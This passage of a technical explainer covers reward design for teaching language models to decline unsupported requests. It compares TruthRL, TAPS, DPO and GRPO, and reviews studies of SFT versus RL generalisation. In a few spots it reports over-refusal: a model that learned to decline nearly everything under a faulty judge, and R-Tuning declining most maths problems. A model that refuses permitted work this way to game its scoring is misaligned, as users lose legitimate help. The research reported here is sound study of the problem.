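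The same thing happens under the three-way reward if every response is wrong. A model that declines a refund request 3% of the time would produce at least one decline in only 22% of groups of eight responses. In the other groups, training has no decline to reinforce. A short round of supervised training on declines can raise the starting rate.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had another language model judge the answers. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, when the prompt included retrieved documents.

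| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave about 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the model trained with the two-way reward, but also about 4 fewer correct ones. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-way model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the two-way model got nearly all of them wrong.

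Results were less favourable without retrieved documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. When both had retrieved documents, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 (21.0% against 28.3%). It also gave fewer correct ones, about 51% against 65%, so the comparison partly reflects how often each model answered.

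The higher the reward for declining, the more confident the model should be before it answers. Under the break-even rule, it should answer when its confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75% for rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 respectively. On CRAG, the model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions at these three settings, and gave wrong answers to 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%. Correct answers fell from 57.7% at the lowest reward to 50.5% at the highest.

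*TruthRL*'s default reward gives every decline 0. The one change needed for the travel assistant is to give +1 for declining a refund request, because that request has no correct call and declining is the right output.

| Request | Correct call | Decline | Wrong or invented call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unsupported | – | +1 | −1 |

Wei and colleagues tried something similar. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, and if none was correct, they classed the question as beyond the model's knowledge and gave a reward of +1 for declining it. The average score, correct answers minus wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the classification went out of date as the model learned during training. That problem shouldn't affect the assistant, because it can't arrange refunds regardless of what the model has learned.

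An inaccurate scoring program can do more damage than a poorly chosen reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a rule-based one, the model learned to decline almost everything. It answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and practically none correctly. If the judge marks many good answers as wrong, declining becomes the safest option. A program that scores booking calls could cause the same problem by treating "4 May" and "04/05" as different dates, so the builder should standardize values before comparing them.

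### Training on the model's own current responses

GRPO always trains on responses the current model has just written, which are called on-policy data. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, which may include errors the model no longer makes or never made. For example, if the travel assistant wrongly calls `change_flight`, but the rejected responses came from another model that wrongly called `refund_flight`, the pairs mostly discourage an error the assistant doesn't make.

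A compromise is to run DPO in rounds, using the updated model to generate new responses before each round. Wei and colleagues compared the three approaches on Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four sets of questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| DPO in rounds, after round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
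| DPO in rounds, after round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training on a fixed set of preference pairs hardly changed how often the model declined. Training on fresh pairs helped for three rounds, but the fourth undid much of the gain, so developers who use this method should test the model after every round and keep the best version. The best DPO model and the GRPO model answered the same share of questions correctly but differed in how many of the remaining questions they declined.

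This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because GRPO also uses a different loss and a three-way reward. Ross and colleagues also got good results from a fixed set of pairs. Still, using the model's own errors as rejected responses takes little work, because the assistant's logs already contain the raw output for every request. The builder can pair a wrong `change_flight` call from the logs with the decline that should have replaced it. Any requests used this way must stay out of the test set.

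### Leaving the decision outside the model

Once a model has learned when to decline, the builder can't easily make it more or less cautious. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead propose training the model only to answer correctly, then using a separate confidence score and an adjustable threshold to decide which answers to withhold. They call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select".

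The proposal came from an analysis of why *TruthRL* works. At a given coverage $c$, the share of questions answered, a method can reduce its risk either by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\, G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have answered incorrectly.

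Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 70 of the questions and declines the other 30. Training corrected a net 5 answers among the 70, and the original model got 24 of the 30 declined questions wrong. That leaves $40 - 5 - 24 = 11$ errors among 70 answers, a risk of 15.7%. The formula gives the same result, $0.571 - 0.071 - 0.343 = 0.157$.

Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that *TruthRL* declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. Using semantic entropy to withhold the same number of the original model's answers gave 84.6%, while a weaker confidence score, based on the average log-probability of the answer, gave 59.5%. *TruthRL*, which was designed to teach models when to decline, was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to decline. Its advantage came from better answers.

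TAPS combines better answers with the separate score. Its best version used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states whether the answer is correct. At the same coverage, this version's average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than *TruthRL*'s, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the reward for declining during training. The lead over *TruthRL* depends on Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was about 5 points better; it was 0.3 points worse on average on the other two models. R-Tuning and UCPO look weaker, since applying semantic entropy to the untrained model gave a lower average risk than either.

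The stronger argument for TAPS is that a builder can use one trained model for both a cautious application and a bold one by changing the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues trained *TruthRL* with the three rewards for declining, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. Wei and colleagues had seen it vary by about 18 points on CRAG. The difference might be because only Wei and colleagues included retrieved documents in their prompts, but a builder shouldn't count on the reward to set the decline rate.

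The probe needs refitting after the accuracy training. That training often weakened the confidence signals that other methods rely on, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, but a newly fitted probe worked about as well as before.

All of these experiments used factual questions, where declining is right when the answer would otherwise be wrong. The travel assistant must also decline requests that it may misread with complete confidence, such as the cancellation request that semantic entropy fails to flag. A probe might catch the wrong booking call, but only if its training data includes calls for unsupported requests that are labelled as wrong. Training for accuracy only on supported requests could also remove the model's tendency to decline, as the two-way reward did on CRAG, and leave the probe as the only protection. A cautious approach would keep unsupported requests in the accuracy training, with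 `decline()` as the correct output, and use the probe as a second check.

### Whether preferences and rewards generalise better

People often choose these methods over supervised training because they are supposed to work better on unfamiliar inputs. Kirk and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that models trained with RLHF handled new inputs better than supervised ones but produced less varied text. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did well on familiar tasks but often failed when the instructions changed, while models further trained with reinforcement learning handled the changes better.

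Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the supervised part of Chu and colleagues' experiment and traced the failure to the training prompts. One of their two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts gave them new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. The supervised models kept writing the old words. When the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B with the new names but scored its output by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but wasn't using the new names.

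They then gave each training prompt its own random names for the moves. In a separate change, they added step-by-step reasoning to the training responses. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates. The column for new names shows the average over three sets of names.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | New names for moves | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
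| With varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 9% |
| With reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% |
| With both | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 10% |

Varied prompts solved the problem with new names, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. The second task, an arithmetic card game, gave similar results except when it used five cards instead of four. In that case, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 37% of the time after reinforcement learning and 23% after the best supervised training.

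These results refute the idea that supervised models can only memorise, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. A Qwen3 model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the step-by-step demonstrations, so the supervised models benefited indirectly from that training. Lin, Sang and colleagues list no reinforcement-learning run with varied prompts, and such a run might have closed some of the gap. They picked the best version of each model by its average score on these same tests, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

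Wei and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. They gave models trained on CRAG a set of school maths problems. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.0% of them. It solved 16.3% after supervised training on bare answers, 79.5% after supervised training on reasoning it had written itself, and 84.6% after reinforcement learning with *TruthRL*. Most of the drop to 16.3% therefore came from the form of the training data, not from the use of supervised training.

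Learning to decline carried over less evenly. The R-Tuning model had learned on CRAG to say "I don't know" far too readily, and it declined 91.3% of the maths problems. The *TruthRL* model declined 2.7%. The version trained on its own reasoning declined only 0.9%, although its data also included "I don't know" responses. A travel assistant trained on bare declines could likewise decline too often when the airline adds a new function.

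DPO has a separate weakness on data unlike its training data. After DPO, the implicit reward in the loss can rank any two responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues compared its rankings with those of separately trained reward models, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On data like the training data, the two methods were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the separate model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and DPO was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most. DPO also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

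These are modest gaps in ranking accuracy, and a model can rank two responses wrongly without writing either. The gaps matter more when the builder uses the implicit reward to label new pairs for another round of DPO. In one experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, two more rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% when a separate reward model labeled the pairs, and to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used. Most of this problem is avoidable for the travel assistant, because people can label the requests as supported or unsupported and a program can check the calls against those labels.

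Theory has contributed little here so far. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the gap between a model's performance on training prompts and its performance on new ones. The limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training prompts, so four times as many would halve it. The proof assumes a linear reward and new prompts from the same population as the training prompts, so it doesn't cover, for example, refund requests at an airline whose training data had none.

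The studies also tested different kinds of new input. Both Chu and colleagues and Lin, Sang and colleagues changed the instructions or the difficulty of puzzles, where declining was never the right response. Wei and colleagues used new sets of questions, which a model might be unable to answer. Ross and colleagues took their training and test requests from different collections and listed the available functions in the prompt, which makes their experiment the closest to the travel assistant's situation. None of these studies reports results for requests that fall outside a set of worked examples in the prompt.

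A company with many assistants could run that experiment. It would train one copy of a model on correct responses and another on preference pairs for the same requests, using prompts from, say, 20 assistants, each with its own functions and examples. It would then test both copies on five assistants left out of training, using equal numbers of unfamiliar supported requests and unsupported requests that resemble supported ones. The supervised copy should get varied prompts and as much training as the other copy, because differences in the data could otherwise determine the result, as they did in the puzzles.
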